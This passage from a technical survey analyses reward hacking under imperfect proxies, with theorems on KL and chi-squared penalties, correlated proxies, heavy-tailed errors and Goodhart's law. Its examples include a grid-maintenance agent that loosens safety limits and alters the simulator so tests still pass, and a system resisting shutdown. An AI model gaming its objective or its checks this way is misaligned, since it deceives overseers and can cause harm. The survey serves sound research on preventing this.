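KL divergence averages only the logarithm of π/π₀, so a rare response can become vastly more likely while adding little to the divergence. Song and colleagues calculate that if KL divergence is limited to ε, the ratio can reach exp(ε/p) for a response with probability p under the new policy. With a limit of 0.1, a response that the new policy gives 1 per cent of the time can be 22,000 times as likely as it was under the reference policy. The reward model's training data may have included nothing like it. If the proxy's errors are heavy-tailed, so that huge overestimates are not vanishingly rare, a policy can exploit them with almost no increase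 in KL divergence.

Chi-squared divergence penalises such changes much more heavily. It is the average of (π/π₀ − 1)² over responses sampled from the reference policy. In the case just described, the KL divergence is about 0.09 and the chi-squared divergence is about 220.

*Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and colleagues, 2024) points out that chi-squared divergence also indicates how far the reward model's accuracy carries over to the new policy. If the reward model's root-mean-square error on the reference policy's responses is ε, its average error on the new policy's responses is at most ε√(1 + χ²). KL divergence gives no such bound. With a chi-squared divergence of 220, the average error could be up to about 15ε.

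The two penalties also lead to different optimal policies. If rewards range from 0 to M, a KL penalty lets the ratio π/π₀ grow as fast as exp(M/β), while adding a chi-squared term limits it to roughly 1 + M/β. In the example with the rare response, a penalty of β/2 times the chi-squared divergence, with β = 0.001, produces a policy that gives the poor response 42 per cent of the time instead of always and has a quality of 0.69. Equal values of β don't make the two penalties equally strict, so it is fairer to compare them at their best settings. The chi-squared penalty then has a small advantage, with a quality of 0.878 compared with 0.862 for the KL penalty. Its larger benefit is that a poor choice of β reduces quality less.

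Huang and colleagues turn this into χPO, a one-line change to DPO that penalises both divergences. They prove that, with a suitable β, the learned policy's true reward is lower than any chosen policy's by at most a constant times √((1 + χ²)/n), where n is the number of comparisons and χ² is the chosen policy's divergence from the reference policy. The result assumes Bradley-Terry preferences and a model that can represent the regularised optimum, and the constant grows exponentially with the range of the rewards. Comparable bounds for DPO and ordinary RLHF depend on the least well covered policy that the model can represent, even if a well covered policy would be good enough.

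### Correlated proxies

Nothing so far assures a designer that optimising an imperfect proxy will help. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) offers an assurance that requires only a correlation. The paper defines a correlated proxy as a reward whose correlation ρ with the true reward is positive across the states and actions that the reference policy visits. The two rewards may differ by any amount on other states and actions.

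Laidlaw and colleagues give the example of a traffic simulator in which a few autonomous cars can influence the flow of human drivers. Average speed is a reasonable proxy for short commutes because the two go together in ordinary traffic. But cars that optimise average speed block the motorway's on-ramps, which keeps the motorway fast and leaves everyone on the ramps waiting indefinitely. Laidlaw and colleagues define reward hacking as an outcome of this kind, in which optimising the proxy makes the true reward lower than the reference policy's.

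Their bound follows from splitting one reward into a part correlated with the other and a remainder. We first standardise both rewards to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 under the reference policy. Let G be the new policy's gain in standardised proxy reward, and T its gain in standardised true reward.

1. Write the true reward as ρ times the proxy plus a residual. Under the reference policy, the residual has mean 0 and variance 1 − ρ², and it is uncorrelated with the proxy.
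2. Average both sides over the new policy's behaviour. Then T equals ρG plus the residual's average under the new policy.
3. That average equals the reference policy's average of (π/π₀ − 1) times the residual. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, its size is at most the product of the two factors' root-mean-squares, which is √χ² × √(1 − ρ²).

The true gain is therefore at least

T ≥ ρG − √((1 − ρ²)χ²).

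The theorem that Laidlaw and colleagues state is slightly different, because they split the proxy instead of the true reward. The same steps then give G ≤ ρT + √((1 − ρ²)χ²), which rearranges to

T ≥ (G − √((1 − ρ²)χ²)) / ρ.

Whenever this version guarantees an improvement, it guarantees a larger one than the first version does. Laidlaw and colleagues show that the highest value the bound can take for a given divergence rises with ρ, so dividing by ρ does not favour a weak correlation.

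In the rare-response example, ρ is 0.88. At β = 0.1, the theorem guarantees that quality rises by at least 0.056, and it actually rises by 0.081. At β = 0.01, the guaranteed rise is 0.039 and the actual rise is 0.041. At β = 0.001, the chi-squared divergence is 49, and the bound allows quality to fall by up to 0.373. It actually falls by 0.343. The bound is therefore positive at the two settings where quality rises and negative at the one where it falls, even though the proxy reward is highest at β = 0.001.

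An improvement is certain only if the proxy gain G exceeds √(1 − ρ²) times √χ². Since G can never exceed √χ², a weak correlation leaves only a narrow range of gains that guarantee an improvement. At ρ = 0.88, G must reach 48 per cent of its maximum for that divergence, and at ρ = 0.5 it must reach 87 per cent. Laidlaw and colleagues construct tasks in which some policy improves on the reference policy under both rewards, yet the bound is not above zero for any policy. In these tasks, a designer who maximised the bound would keep the reference policy.

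The guarantee has other limits. It compares the new policy with the reference policy, not the best one, so it bounds regret only if the reference policy is already good. It also excludes any policy that does something the reference policy never does. Most importantly, the designer has to know ρ, which requires at least some measurements of the true reward.

### Penalising visits instead of actions

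In tasks with many steps, the chi-squared divergence in the theorem compares the two policies' visit counts, normalised to sum to one, which Laidlaw and colleagues call occupancy measures. The KL penalty in RLHF instead compares the policies' action probabilities in each state.

The difference matters because small changes in action probabilities can add up. Laidlaw and colleagues construct a task in which one state has a high true reward and a low proxy reward, and one action there moves the agent permanently to a second state where the rewards are reversed. Suppose the reference policy takes that action 1 per cent of the time and the new policy 2 per cent. The KL divergence between their actions in the first state is only 0.004. But with a discount factor of 0.99, the new policy visits that state a third less. They use this construction to prove that no penalty from a broad family of divergences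 between action probabilities, including KL and chi-squared, can rule out reward hacking in every task.

This problem doesn't arise for a chatbot that answers a single prompt. The prompt is the only state and the model has no influence on it, so the two kinds of divergence are equal. They differ when a model's actions affect its later inputs, as they do when it uses tools or holds a long conversation.

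Laidlaw and colleagues tested the penalties in five settings, including the traffic simulator and RLHF for a language model. In a pandemic simulator, the proxy omitted the political cost of lockdowns. In a simulator of diabetes patients, it measured the cost of insulin instead of health. In a small grid, a robot watered tomatoes but could also stand in a sprinkler that made them all look watered. Visit counts are hard to compute in large environments, so they trained a second network to tell the two policies' behaviour apart and estimated the divergence from its output. They call the method occupancy-regularized policy optimization (ORPO). The table gives the median true reward over five runs at each method's best penalty strength.

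| Setting | Reference policy | No penalty | KL on actions | Chi-squared on states | Chi-squared on states and actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −2.18 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −10.68 | −11.17 |
| Glucose (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −54.7 | −47.6 |
| Tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.07 | 9.17 |
| RLHF | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | – | 16.94 |

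Training without a penalty did far worse than the reference policy in every setting, even though every proxy was correlated with the true reward. The KL penalty on actions prevented most of the damage, but in the pandemic and glucose simulators it produced little or no improvement on the reference policy. Penalising differences from the reference policy in how often states and actions are visited did better than the KL penalty on actions in all four settings where the two approaches differ. Penalising differences in state visits alone was less reliable, and in the traffic setting it did worse than the KL penalty on actions.

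These results support applying the penalty to state visits instead of actions more strongly than they support replacing KL with chi-squared. In the pandemic simulator, the best result (−10.24) came from a KL penalty on state visits. In RLHF, the chi-squared penalty's lead of 0.13 is smaller than the variation between runs with the KL penalty. However, the chi-squared penalties tended to work over a wider range of strengths, which matters because the researchers used the true reward to pick the best strength, and a designer who has only a proxy cannot do that.

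### Optimising against the worst case

ORPO still optimises one proxy. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, start from the same assumption but consider every reward that has correlation ρ with the proxy under the reference policy. They look for the policy with the highest worst-case reward over this set.

The worst case has an exact formula. In the notation used above, the guaranteed gain is

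T ≥ ρG − √((1 − ρ²)(χ² − G²)).

The new bound sharpens the first by subtracting G² from the divergence. Part of the policy's divergence consists of doing more of what the proxy favours, and that part cannot do harm through the residual, because the residual is uncorrelated with the proxy. The new bound guarantees an improvement in exactly the same cases as Laidlaw and colleagues' theorem, but the guaranteed improvement is at least as large, and no better bound is possible from ρ, G and χ² alone.

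A second version of the method assumes that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as speed and acceleration in traffic. The worst-case weights then show the designer which features a policy neglects.

Liu and colleagues tested their methods in the same five settings. Both versions had better worst-case rewards than ORPO and remained competitive on the true reward. In the traffic and pandemic simulators, Liu and colleagues also drew 1,000 possible true rewards at each of several levels of correlation. The basic version had the highest average reward and the lowest variance over a wide range of correlation levels. The feature-based version did worse when the true reward included features it had not trained on.

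The worst-case comparison favours the new methods because they train on worst-case reward. Part of ORPO's disadvantage also came from its implementation. Its second network was trained too little to estimate the divergence accurately, so the policy still sometimes visited places the reference policy never did. When Liu and colleagues trained that network more thoroughly, ORPO's worst-case reward improved.

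Both methods still require knowing ρ. Liu and colleagues report that there is no principled way to choose its value. They tried several values in each setting and settled on ones between 0.3 and 0.9. Their guarantee holds only if the real correlation is at least as favourable as the one they assume.

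## The case against relying on an imperfect proxy

Some researchers doubt that designers will ever know enough about an imperfect proxy to optimise it safely, and they have proved several theorems to support this view. Some of these theorems show only that harm is possible, while others show that it is certain but rely on much stronger assumptions.

### Unhackable proxies

Skalse and colleagues call a proxy and a target *hackable* if some change of policy raises the proxy return while lowering the true return, and *unhackable* otherwise. They leave out how a training algorithm might find such a change, because training takes unpredictable paths and often ends at a suboptimal policy.

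"Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking" gives the example of a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to its owner. Suppose the proxy gives 1 for the attic, 1 for the bedroom and nothing for the kitchen. If the robot always cleans the same set of rooms, this proxy is unhackable, since no set has a higher proxy score than another but a lower true value. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning both other rooms. Overlooking differences in value can also make a proxy hackable. If the rooms are worth 1, 1.5 and 2, a proxy that gives 1 for each is unhackable. But if the kitchen is worth 3, the same proxy ranks the attic and bedroom together (worth 2.5) above the kitchen alone.

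The first proxy becomes hackable once the robot can randomise. Cleaning only the kitchen every day has a proxy score of 0 and a true value of 1. Cleaning only the attic, and only on half of all days, scores 0.5 on both. Switching from the first policy to the second raises the proxy score and halves the true value. Skalse and colleagues proved that when policies can randomise freely, there is always some switch that raises the proxy score and lowers the true value, unless the two rewards are equivalent or one of them is constant.

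The proof uses the space of visit counts, where each policy is a point and returns are linear. For a choice between three answers, this space is a triangle. For any policy inside it, the policies with the same true return lie on a straight line through that point, and those with the same proxy return lie on another. If the lines cross, they divide the area around the point into four wedges, and in one of these the proxy return is higher and the true return lower than at the point. To avoid this, the lines must coincide and both returns must rise on the same side. Because returns are linear, the two rewards then rank all policies in the triangle the same way.

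A very small change in policy can raise the proxy return while lowering the true return. Take the earlier proxy that scores answers A, B and C at 1, 0.1 and 0, against true rewards of 1, 0.8 and 0. If a model gives each answer a third of the time, moving two percentage points of probability away from B, one to A and one to C, raises the proxy return by 0.008 and lowers the true return by 0.006. Because small changes are enough, considering only nearly optimal or nearly deterministic policies does not avoid the problem. Both sets still contain policies that can be changed slightly in every direction, and the theorem applies to any such set.

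Tasks with many steps need an extra argument, because averaging two policies' action probabilities does not average their visit counts. Suppose one policy always goes left along a corridor and another always goes right. Averaging their action probabilities gives an agent that tosses a coin at every step and wanders around the middle, while averaging their visit counts gives the counts of an agent that tosses one coin at the start and then goes all the way left or right. Skalse and colleagues show that within a small region of policies that give every action some probability, the visit counts can still vary in every possible direction, so the wedge argument also works for these tasks.

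The result changes if the agent must choose from a finite list, such as all deterministic policies. As long as the policies do not all lie on one line in the space of visit counts, the designer can find an unhackable proxy that is not equivalent to the target. One way is to rotate the target reward's direction gradually until it first gives equal value to two policies that the target ranked differently. The new reward no longer distinguishes those policies, but it has not reversed the order of any pair. However, few pairs may be able to tie in this way. In an environment with two states and two actions, rewards can put the four deterministic policies in 12 different orders. In each order, only two of the six pairs can tie without making all four policies equal.

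Skalse and colleagues conclude that a reward for a narrow task is always hackable relative to a target that covers everything people value. They recommend using learned rewards to help find a policy in a controlled setting, then testing that policy before deployment.

They also concede that their definition is "arguably too strict". It counts behaviour with a low proxy reward and a high true reward, even if training would never produce it. A robot learning to wash dishes will not discover a solution to climate change, so it hardly matters that its proxy would undervalue one. The definition also does not account for the size of the loss. The earlier proxy with scores of 0.85, 0.95 and 0 is hackable, but no improvement in its score can lower the true reward by more than 0.28. The theorem therefore rules out a proxy that is safe for every possible change of policy, but it does not estimate how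 often training will produce a harmful change, or how harmful that change will be.

### Features the proxy leaves out

A stronger claim is that optimising an incomplete proxy must eventually do harm. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) describes the world by a list of attributes that a person cares about. More of any attribute is better, but each uses up limited resources and has a lowest possible value. The proxy increases with some of the attributes and does not depend on the rest.

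Their first theorem is that if optimisation settles on a final state, every attribute missing from the proxy is at its lowest possible value. If one were higher, the system could lower it slightly, use the freed resources on an attribute that the proxy includes, and so raise the proxy score.

They illustrate the model with a system that recommends online content. The designer cares equally about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community, and the squares of the four values can sum to at most 100. Suppose no value can fall below 0, and the system starts with 2 for revenue and engagement and 6.8 for diversity and well-being, for a total of about 17.6. Optimising a proxy made up of revenue and engagement at first moves resources to where they do more good. If the system keeps the two attributes in each pair equal, the total rises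 to 20, when all four are at 5, and then falls to about 14.1, when revenue and engagement are at 7.1 and the other two are at 0.

The main theorem gives a condition under which the loss can be arbitrarily large. Ignoring the lower limits, the condition is that any sufficiently large change to the world, in any direction, is either impossible or brings utility below any level we choose. Optimising any incomplete proxy will then push true utility below that level, provided that some missing attribute can fall far enough. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that the condition is also necessary for this guarantee. The condition holds, for example, when the benefit from each extra unit of resources spent on an attribute keeps shrinking towards zero, given some technical assumptions about how utilities and costs add up.

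The philosopher Sven Neth, in *Against Proxy Optimization*, makes two objections to this condition. First, the attributes missing from the proxy may not be able to fall far enough to outweigh the gain in the proxy. Suppose utility is x + y, resources limit 2ˣ + 2ʸ to 20, neither attribute can fall below 0, and the proxy is x alone. Optimisation ends with x at about 4.25 and y at 0, for a utility of about 4.25. That is worse than a starting point of x = y = 3, where utility is 6, but better than x = y = 2, where it is 4. Second, the condition excludes any utility function with a lower limit, so the theorem doesn't apply to those functions, even though optimising a proxy can still do harm under them.

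Neth replaces the condition with one that compares the outcome with the present. Suppose some attribute missing from the proxy is now above its minimum, and every possible state with that attribute at its minimum is worse than the present state. By the first theorem, optimising the proxy will then eventually make things worse than they are now. The start at 3 and 3 meets this condition, but the start at 2 and 2 does not. This argument is more convincing because it does not assume unlimited losses, and a designer can at least ask whether the condition holds in a particular case. But like the original theorem, it concerns only where optimisation ends up, so optimising the proxy may do a lot of good first.

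A proxy can also fail by rewarding an instrumental goal, meaning something useful only as a step towards the real goal. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) analyses proxies that give such goals a small reward. Suppose the real goal gives a reward of M but takes 1,000 steps to reach each time, which averages M/1,000 per step. If the proxy gives M/20 for each step spent at the instrumental goal, staying there forever yields 50 times as much reward per step. The paper calls this confusing reward with value. Potential-based shaping avoids the problem because it subtracts the bonus when the agent leaves.

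Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell suggest two remedies. If the system can hold constant every attribute the proxy omits, and the proxy values the others correctly, each gain in the proxy is an equal gain in true utility. Alternatively, the designer can keep revising the proxy so that it always covers the attributes that currently matter most relative to the resources they use. If the system wastes nothing and changes the world slowly enough, each stage improves true utility. Combining the two remedies leads to the best possible state if the proxy always includes the attributes with the highest and lowest marginal value.

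Neth points out that these remedies require the designer to measure every attribute at some stage, and a designer who could do that would have little need for a proxy. The NeurIPS meta-review of *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2020) also mentions a concern about how far the results apply to current systems.

### Errors with heavy tails

The omitted-features theorem places no limit on how far the system can move from its starting point, but developers of chat models do, usually with a KL penalty. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that this may not be enough. They write the proxy reward U as V + X, where V is the true value of a response and X is the proxy's error, and ask what happens when the error is heavy-tailed. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding x shrinks more slowly than any exponential function of x, as it does for power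 laws but not for the normal distribution, which is light-tailed.

Their construction starts with a reference policy whose proxy reward is heavy-tailed:

1. Choose a high threshold t, and let q be the probability that a response from the reference policy scores above t.
2. Raise that probability to c/t, where c is the desired gain, by making every response above the threshold more likely by the same factor. Make all other responses slightly less likely.
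3. Since the favoured responses score more than t and appear c/t of the time, the average proxy reward rises by about c or more.

The KL divergence is about (c/t) × log(c/(tq)). With a heavy tail, log(1/q) grows more slowly than t, so the divergence goes to zero as t grows.

The table shows this construction with c = 10 for two reference policies. The probability of exceeding t is 1/t³ under the heavy-tailed policy and e⁻ᵗ under the light-tailed one.

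| Threshold | New probability of exceeding it | KL divergence, heavy tail | KL divergence, light tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 in 100 | 0.15 | 9.9 |
| 100,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 0.0024 | 10.0 |
| 10,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.00003 | 10.0 |

Every heavy-tailed policy in the table gains about 15 in average proxy reward, and every light-tailed one gains about 10. With the light tail, gaining 10 requires a KL divergence of at least 7.6.

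The policy in the last row behaves as before all but one time in a million. If true value is light-tailed, such a small divergence can barely change its average, even though the proxy reward rises a lot. Since c can be any size, the proxy reward can be made as high as we like. Kwa and colleagues call this *catastrophic Goodhart*, after Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good one once people make it a target. They prove that the construction works for language models, where the reward depends only on the finished text.

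Such policies exist, but training may not find them. With a heavy-tailed proxy reward, the normalising constant Z in the formula for the KL-regularised optimum is infinite for every β, so no policy is optimal and the outcome depends on the training algorithm. Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that proxy reward and KL divergence will both grow without limit, and true value might then rise too. They are more pessimistic about training that holds KL divergence at a fixed value, because true value is then bounded above and they expect the model to trade quality for increasingly extreme errors.

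Light-tailed errors that are independent of true value have the opposite effect. The optimal policy multiplies each response's probability by exp(U/β) = exp(V/β) × exp(X/β), and independence means the second factor has the same average at every level of true value. So if Z is finite, the policy has exactly the same distribution of true value as if the model had trained on V itself, and the errors' only effect is to increase the KL divergence. If V has no upper limit, average true value grows without bound as β falls towards zero.

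Kwa and colleagues find the same contrast when a developer discards every response below a threshold proxy score. If true value and error are independent and normal with mean 0 and equal variance, each accounts on average for half of a high score, so a response that scores 10 has an expected true value of 5. If the error has a much heavier tail than the true value, a very high score almost always results from a huge error. As the threshold rises, the average true value of the remaining responses then approaches the average for all responses.

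### Measurements of reward models

To find out which case applies in practice, Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models: one with 1.4 billion parameters, and Starling 7B-alpha, with 7 billion. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens with each model, and used Starling to score 16,000 texts written by the chat model Llama 2. The rewards looked roughly normally distributed in most of these tests. Starling's scores for random tokens were ambiguous, but its scores for Llama 2's texts, the more realistic test, showed no sign of a heavy tail.

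Sampling rarely reaches the extreme tail, so the researchers also searched for token sequences with unusually high rewards. Llama was so unlikely to produce the highest-scoring sequence that a policy using it 1 per cent of the time would have had a KL divergence of about 13 from Llama, while raising the average reward by less than 0.03. A policy could gain far more reward with the same divergence by choosing among Llama's ordinary responses.

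This is reassuring about these two models, but the evidence is limited. The search covered a tiny fraction of more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible sequences. The researchers also measured the total reward rather than the error, though a light-tailed total would be unusual if the error were heavy-tailed. Future reward models may be heavy-tailed, since heavy tails are common in other fields such as finance.

A designer can rule out heavy tails by bounding the reward, but this is a problem when the differences between extreme outcomes matter. An agent that trades shares on a capped measure of profit has no reason to prefer a large loss to a ruinous one if both are past the cap. Bounds also don't make a proxy safe, since every score was between 0 and 1 in the earlier example of a rare response with an inflated score. Another option is to penalize chi-squared divergence, because it is about 100,000 for the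 first heavy-tailed policy in the table and grows with the threshold.

The reassuring theorem also assumes that the error is independent of true value, which is rarely plausible for a learned reward. It implies that independent light-tailed errors cannot cause true reward to decline during training, yet other researchers have observed such declines. Kwa and colleagues suggest that this discrepancy arises because the errors are not independent of true value, since text that exploits a reward model's errors may also have features that people dislike.

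The theorem's conclusion can fail even when the proxy's errors average zero at every level of true value. Suppose true value follows a standard normal distribution, and the proxy is exact except for responses with a true value between −1 and 1, where its errors have a standard deviation of 2. The highest scores then belong mostly to ordinary responses with large positive errors. As the score threshold rises, the average true value of the responses above it levels off at about 1 instead of growing without bound.

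### Benign, weak and strong forms of Goodhart's law

The harm from optimisation therefore depends on the tails of the error and on how the error relates to the goal. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) examines whether the proxy and the goal remain correlated among the options with the highest proxy scores. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) extends this work and distinguishes four outcomes.

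| Form of the law | What happens to the goal as selection tightens | Correlation among the options kept |
|---|---|---|
| None | its average rises to its maximum | stays positive |
| Benign | its average rises to its maximum | falls to zero |
| Weak | its average stays below some level short of the maximum | not part of the definition |
| Strong | its average falls to its minimum | not part of the definition |

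The benign form is easy to mistake for a failure. If the goal and the error are independent and normally distributed, choosing options with higher proxy scores still gives better results on average, even though the correlation between proxy and goal eventually vanishes among the top options. Majka and El-Mhamdi prove that this remains true when the goal and the error are correlated, as long as the goal varies more than the error. Their formula also shows that selection makes the goal worse when the error varies more than the goal and has a strong enough negative correlation with it. But the proxy and the goal are then negatively correlated from the start, so a designer with a few measurements of the goal would probably notice.

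A proxy with heavy-tailed errors can fail with less warning. El-Mhamdi and Hoang show that when a power-law error has a thicker tail than the goal, the proxy and the goal can be well correlated overall but negatively correlated among the top options. They calculate roughly how selective one can safely be with such errors. With an overall correlation of 0.9, keeping fewer than about half of the options can be counterproductive. With 0.99 the limit is about 14 per cent, and keeping only the top 1 per cent requires a correlation of 0.99995. One can be far more selective when errors are normally distributed. By their formula for that case, a correlation of 0.99 lets one pick about the best option in 50 billion before the proxy loses much of its value as a guide.

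Majka and El-Mhamdi also give an example in which a thinner tail for the error is worse. The goal's value is never negative, and large errors occur mainly when it is close to zero. A larger b means a thinner tail for the error, and among options that score above m, the goal's average value shrinks roughly as 1/mᵇ⁻¹. For options that score above 10, this is about 0.01 when b is 3 and 0.001 when b is 4. The example is artificial, but it shows that a designer cannot judge a proxy from the thickness of the error's tail alone.

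### How much information a safe objective needs

All these results concern a particular kind of flaw in the proxy. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) ask instead how much information about the target a proxy must contain before a highly capable system can safely optimise that proxy. They study *consequentialist* objectives, which reward outcomes however the system brings them about. In their setting, the designer must choose the proxy before learning which outcomes the environment allows, whereas the system has complete information about the environment.

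Marklund and colleagues define catastrophe relative to two values. The *contemporary value* is the best expected true reward of a system that acts without knowing anything about the environment or the target. Such a system is useless but mostly harmless, like an untrained robot that falls over and lies still. The *primordial value* is the best expected true reward of a system that knows the environment perfectly but pursues an arbitrary objective. This system may rearrange the world in ways that nobody wants, and they take its value to be close to zero and far below the contemporary value. They count an expected true reward as catastrophic if it falls below a chosen safety threshold v between the two values.

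Their theorem states that avoiding catastrophe requires the proxy to carry at least

D(v‖w) / p

bits of information about the true reward. Here w is the primordial value plus half the standard deviation of the true reward that goes with it. D(v‖w) is the KL divergence, in bits, between a coin that lands heads with probability v and one that does so with probability w. The number p measures attainability. For each outcome, it takes the highest probability with which a fully informed system could bring that outcome about, averaged over possible environments, and p is the largest of these averages.

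Dividing by p reflects the need for contingency plans. Suppose the outcomes fall into a million groups of equal size, and only one randomly chosen group will be attainable. The designer doesn't know which one, so the proxy must pick out a good outcome in nearly every group. It therefore needs about a million times as much information as it would for a single group.

Marklund and colleagues describe an agent that maintains a power grid's software. Its proxy rewards avoiding outages and passing simulated safety tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety limits that trigger them, then alters the simulator so the tests still pass. The designer could forbid both tricks after seeing them, but could not list every trick in advance. Marklund and colleagues suggest that describing a single outcome might take terabytes, and that the designer might need millions or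 billions of safe outcomes.

That estimate is doubtful because the bound depends on how rare safe outcomes are, and finding one of many can take far fewer bits than describing one in full. If v is 0.5, w is 0.01 and p is one in a billion, the theorem requires only about 2.3 billion bits, or 290 megabytes. If p is instead one in a million billion, it requires 290 terabytes. Nobody has measured these quantities for a real system.

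The theorem also assumes that the true reward of one outcome gives no information about the reward of any other, so the system cannot generalise. In a second version, the system generalises perfectly within groups of similar outcomes but not between groups. Marklund and colleagues argue that this hardly helps if similar outcomes are attainable in the same environments. But if a capable system could almost always reach some group, such as the futures in which the grid keeps working safely, p would be close to one and the requirement would almost disappear. The theorem's assumptions are too strong to show that every practical objective is unsafe, so it is best read as an account of what makes an objective hard to specify.

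A companion theorem, called *Goldilocks' Law*, shows that limited capability can make a poor proxy useful. The system now maximises λ times the proxy reward minus the KL divergence from the best uninformed policies. RLHF uses the same kind of objective, with λ corresponding to 1/β. However few bits a proxy is allowed to carry, some proxy and some value of λ give a higher true reward than the contemporary value, provided that the best uninformed policies sometimes differ in how well they do.

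For a small λ, true reward changes by about λ times the covariance between the proxy and true rewards under the reference policy, so any positively correlated proxy helps at first. The theorem doesn't give a designer a value of λ to use. Marklund and colleagues also recommend updating the proxy while the system operates, a case their negative theorem does not cover. That theorem leaves open whether a system that stops learning before deployment is safe, since such a system may not be optimising any objective.

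### Calls for a limit on optimisation

In *Take Goodhart Seriously*, Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue that developers cannot write down exactly what they want, and that training never fully achieves the objective they do write down because models, data and computing power are finite. A gap between intended and actual behaviour is therefore inevitable. They consider the strong form of Goodhart's law the plausible default for general-purpose AI because such a gap is unlikely to meet the narrow conditions for a milder outcome. Since nobody can tell in advance where further optimisation becomes harmful, they call for a principled limit on it.

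The claim about the default goes beyond the theorems. The strong form requires errors that favour bad outcomes in a particular way, and no one has shown that real proxies usually have such errors. Some of the gaps that Maier and colleagues describe also shrink with more data and larger models. Their argument that developers cannot predict the turning point is better supported. The proxy reward did not reveal that point in the example of the rare response either.

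Neth recommends the simpler precaution of stopping optimisation as soon as things are visibly getting worse, then looking for a better proxy. The designer needs to know only whether true utility is rising or falling. This would have worked in the content example, where the decline is gradual and the designer could undo it. It would fail if the first visible harm were irreversible or the system resisted being switched off, the cases that most concern Maier and colleagues.

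## Whether the guarantees hold for limited models: classifiers and control policies

The classical theorem about calibrated losses compares a classifier with the best of all possible functions. Real models can represent only some functions, and minimising a calibrated loss within such a limited class can produce a classifier that is wrong most of the time. Potential-based shaping shifts every policy's return by the same amount, so the best policy in a limited class remains the best.

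### A failure with four data points

Suppose a training set has three points at x = 1 with the label plus and one at x = 10 with the label minus. The model scores each point as wx, where w is its only adjustable number, and predicts plus if the score is positive. It therefore predicts plus for all four points if w is positive, with an error rate of 25 per cent, and minus for all four if w is negative, with an error rate of 75 per cent.

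The three plus points have a margin of w and the minus point has a margin of −10w, so the average hinge loss is

[3 max(0, 1 − w) + max(0, 1 + 10w)] / 4.

The average loss is 1 at w = 0. Moving w to −0.1 raises the loss on each plus point by 0.1 but cuts the loss on the minus point from 1 to 0, which lowers the average to 0.825. No other value of w gives a lower average, so training to the optimum produces the classifier with 75 per cent error.

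Every other convex calibrated loss φ fails in the same way. The total loss is 3φ(w) + φ(−10w), and its slope at w = 0 is 3φ′(0) − 10φ′(0) = −7φ′(0). Calibration requires φ′(0) to be negative, so this slope is positive. A convex function with a positive slope at zero is higher at every positive w than at zero, and lower at some negative w. The total is lowest at w = −0.11 for the exponential loss and at about −0.16 for the logistic loss.

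The score at x = 10 is always ten times the score at x = 1, so a mistake at x = 10 has a large negative margin and a high surrogate loss, although the error rate counts it like any other mistake. With an intercept, the model could score the two inputs at 1 and −1, with no errors and no hinge loss.

Bartlett and colleagues' bound is too loose to help here. An unrestricted classifier could reach zero on both measures, so the bound caps the error rate at 0.825.

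### Guarantees from a margin

Adding an intercept does not always help. *Minimizing The Misclassification Error Rate Using a Surrogate Convex Loss* (Ben-David, Loker and colleagues, 2012) gives an example on a line where linear classifiers fail even with an intercept. Suppose 99 per cent of the data lie 0.01 from the origin, with plus points on the right and minus points on the left. The other 1 per cent lie at a distance of 1, with the labels reversed. Predicting plus on the right has an error rate of 1 per cent. But the outliers are 100 times as far out, so together they have slightly more effect on w than all the other points, and minimising any convex calibrated loss gives a classifier with 99 per cent error. If the bulk of the data lie close enough to the origin, the error can be made arbitrarily close to 100 per cent, however good the best linear classifier is.

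Ben-David and colleagues then show that a margin helps. Suppose all inputs lie within a distance of 1 from the origin, and some linear classifier with weights of length at most B gives all but a fraction ν of the examples a margin of at least 1. This classifier's hinge loss is at most B + 1 on the fraction ν and zero on the rest, so its average hinge loss is at most (B + 1)ν. The classifier that minimises the hinge loss does at least as well, and its error rate is also at most (B + 1)ν because the hinge loss is never below the 0–1 loss.

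If B is 10 and ν is 0.1 per cent, the cap is 1.1 per cent. Ben-David and colleagues also prove that no convex loss can guarantee a cap below half of this (here 0.55 per cent), so the hinge loss is within a factor of two of the best convex loss. The worst case grows with the square of B for the squared hinge loss and exponentially with B for the exponential loss, because both penalise large negative margins more heavily than the hinge loss does.

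The guarantee needs ν to be small compared with 1/B. In the four-point example, dividing the inputs by 10 to fit them within a distance of 1 gives B = 10 and ν = 0.25. The cap is then 2.75, which rules out nothing.

### Label noise and boosting

Random label noise can cause such failures, as outliers can. Boosting algorithms such as AdaBoost combine many weak classifiers into a weighted vote, so the result is a linear classifier whose inputs are the weak classifiers' outputs. Long and Servedio (2010) show in *Random classification noise defeats all convex potential boosters* that randomly flipping a small share of the labels can make such a classifier no more accurate than guessing.

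Their data set has four examples, all with the label plus:

- one at (1, 0), which they call the large-margin example
- one at (γ, 5γ), the "puller"
- two at (γ, −γ), the "penalizers"

Here γ is a small positive number. The classifier that uses only the first coordinate gets all four right, and without noise a booster would too.

Now suppose that 10 per cent of the labels are flipped at random and that γ is 0.05. A high weight on the first coordinate now produces a large loss, because the flipped copies of the large-margin example have a large negative margin. To raise the scores of the remaining examples, the booster also puts weight on the second coordinate, which increases the puller's score by more than it reduces the two penalizers' scores combined. Minimising the exponential loss gives weights of about 1.27 and 2.0. Each penalizer's score is then 0.05 × (1.27 − 2.0), or about −0.04,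 so the classifier gets two of the four original examples wrong.

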